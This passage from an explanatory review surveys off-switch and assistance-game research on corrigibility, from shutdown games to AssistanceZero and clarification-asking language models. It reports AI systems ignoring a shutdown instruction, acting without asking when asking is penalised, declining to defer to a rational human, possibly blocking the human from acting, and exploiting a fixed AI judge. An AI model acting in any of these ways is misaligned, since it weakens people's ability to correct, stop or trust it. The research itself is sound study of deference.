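They first let the game last for many rounds. Suppose an AI has two actions and 100 rounds to play. It proposes the first action and the human tells it to shut down. The AI learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, so it ignores the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next. Adding a "wait" button solves this. The human can then reject one action without ending the game, so a shutdown instruction means that she expects nothing good from the other either.

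The second change was to let the human make mistakes, which are more likely when she has to judge long plans. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small actions that she can judge reliably. This resembles amplification's answer to the two-hundred-page plan and has the same weakness, since harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. One commenter described an extreme case where people approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the complete message will do.

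Asking about every small action also takes up the human's time, so the third change was to add a penalty for asking. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be useless. With the off-switch payoffs and a human who errs 20% of the time, an AI that is 85% confident gains only 0.7 by asking, so a penalty above 0.7 would lead it to act without asking. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game includes such a penalty.

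The failures in these examples were fairly mild. The AIs usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to take the action the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The same commenter was less reassured, and argued that human error does little damage if the AI knows exactly how people err. The serious failures come from a wrong model of the human, which is also the basis of Yudkowsky's objection. One of the post's authors agreed that this was a severe problem and favoured systems that stay uncertain about their model of the human.

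#### A defence from teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, locate part of the problem in robots that ignore the human's efforts to communicate. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. A block at the side is the only sensible next move for the shape that the person wants, but it is one of two sensible moves for the other shape. If the robot initially gives probability b to the right shape and assumes that the person is building as if alone, a side block can raise that probability to no more than

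2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.3, the limit is 0.46, so the robot still assigns a higher probability to the wrong shape. If it starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from completing that shape.

The robot does better if it assumes that she chooses moves partly to inform it. It can then read the side block as a deliberate signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, in a limited class of games, this lets the person convey any goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at first. The result does not cover goals that the robot has never considered. Critics have worried that such robots will misread people who are not trying to teach. The reply is that these robots respond more to what people do, which gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

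### When the AI knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may avoid deferring even to a perfectly rational human whose reward it shares.

In their main example, an AI has written code to delete files from a person's computer. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one. The AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

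| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to allow the code when she has the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. This policy is worth 7/4. She can then also tell which version the AI has written by whether it asks.

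If the AI could tell her which code it had written, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the AI send a wider but still limited range of messages, makes it defer less often. These changes never lower the expected reward, but Garber and colleagues still worry about the loss of deference because a reward function may not capture everything a person cares about.

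Debate and amplification can both tell a person some of what an AI knows, so they might narrow this gap. Neither conveys everything, so both are closer to limited communication, for which the theorem gives no guarantee about deference. They might still be enough if they conveyed every fact that could change this decision, such as the interaction between the patient's drugs. But the AI in these games shares the person's reward, while a debater may gain by leaving something out. A limited search found no study that tested whether either method makes an AI more likely to defer.

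### Solving a large assistance game

Much of this theory concerns very small games. In *AssistanceZero*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an assistant for a much larger game and tested the assistant with people.

The task was to build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. The human player could see a blueprint and the assistant could not. They worked in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions. Both players gained a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lost a point for each incorrect one. The blueprints came from houses people had built in an earlier study, and the team tested the assistant on houses it had not seen in training.

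#### The human model

The assistant needed a simulated partner to train with, so the team recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half with an expert human helper, and compared eight models of how people build. Models that pursued the goal almost optimally built much faster than people but predicted their moves badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best imitation model finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75%. The misspecification problem therefore appeared even in a block-building game, and assuming near-optimal behaviour produced the least helpful assistants.

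#### The algorithm

PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, performed poorly because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The team tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to keep the human from acting and make the moves itself. The best version of PPO built 7% of the house.

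The new algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions:

1. the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
2. the human's next action;
3. which of the assistant's own actions look promising;
4. how much reward will follow.

During training, a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare sequences of moves. Working with the same simulated partner as in the PPO tests, the resulting assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 200 to 158. Without a memory of earlier moves, the assistant contributed nothing useful, which suggests that it was inferring the goal from its partner's actions over time.

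#### The baselines and the human study

The team also built assistants using methods similar to those behind ordinary language models. One learned to predict human building moves, and another was trained further to imitate the expert helper. The table shows averages with the chosen human model.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
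| Predicts human moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates the expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

There was no comparison with full learning from human feedback, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections, often removing the remaining misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

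CIRL predicts that an AI will respond to corrections in this way, and the study is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable. It provides much less evidence about deference, because the goal never changed, the penalty for a mistake was one point, and there was no off switch to resist. Training also relied on a large supply of known blueprints, and nobody has an equivalent for patients' values.

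### Assistance games for language models

The Berkeley team outlined how to train a language model in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user. Another would see the task description and score the result, so an assistant that only fooled the user would score badly. A limited search found no published attempt to do this. The scoring model would also be a fixed AI judge, and the debate experiments show how quickly a model can learn to exploit one.

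Researchers have instead put some of the structure of an assistance game around existing language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a list of goals, written in ordinary language, that can change during a conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The system proposes possible goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version matched or beat systems that kept no such list, although language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring.

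One of their smaller tests is relevant to Yudkowsky's objection. The system had to choose the right answer to each of 30 multiple-choice questions from a list of candidates. The best ranking method chose correctly every time when the list was certain to include the right answer, but its accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods, when a model had to generate the candidates. Careful reasoning about probabilities did not help much when the right answer might be missing from the list.

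Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, came closest to the off-switch calculation. Their system, REVOIR, writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then imagines the possible answers to a question and asks it only if

expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

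In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. Asking less is sensible for trivia, but a patient might not be able to correct a dangerous prescription in time, so designers would have to include such harms when they specify how bad a wrong answer is.

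Longer reasoning alone did not produce the same behaviour. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answer to one reading of the request. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users, and the method looks only one step ahead. The same language model supplies the guesses, their weights and the predicted rewards, so one blind spot could affect all three.

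Other 2026 work trains models to ask questions but doesn't present the task as an assistance game. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training a small model with simulated users, some of whom run out of patience after an unknown time. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model turn by turn and keeps no explicit probabilities over what the user wants. This is close to the approach Shah preferred, in which training rewards the behaviour that CIRL recommends. Without explicit probabilities, designers have no stated confidence level to compare with the 89% at which the AI in the off-switch example stops asking, so they would have to observe when the model stops.
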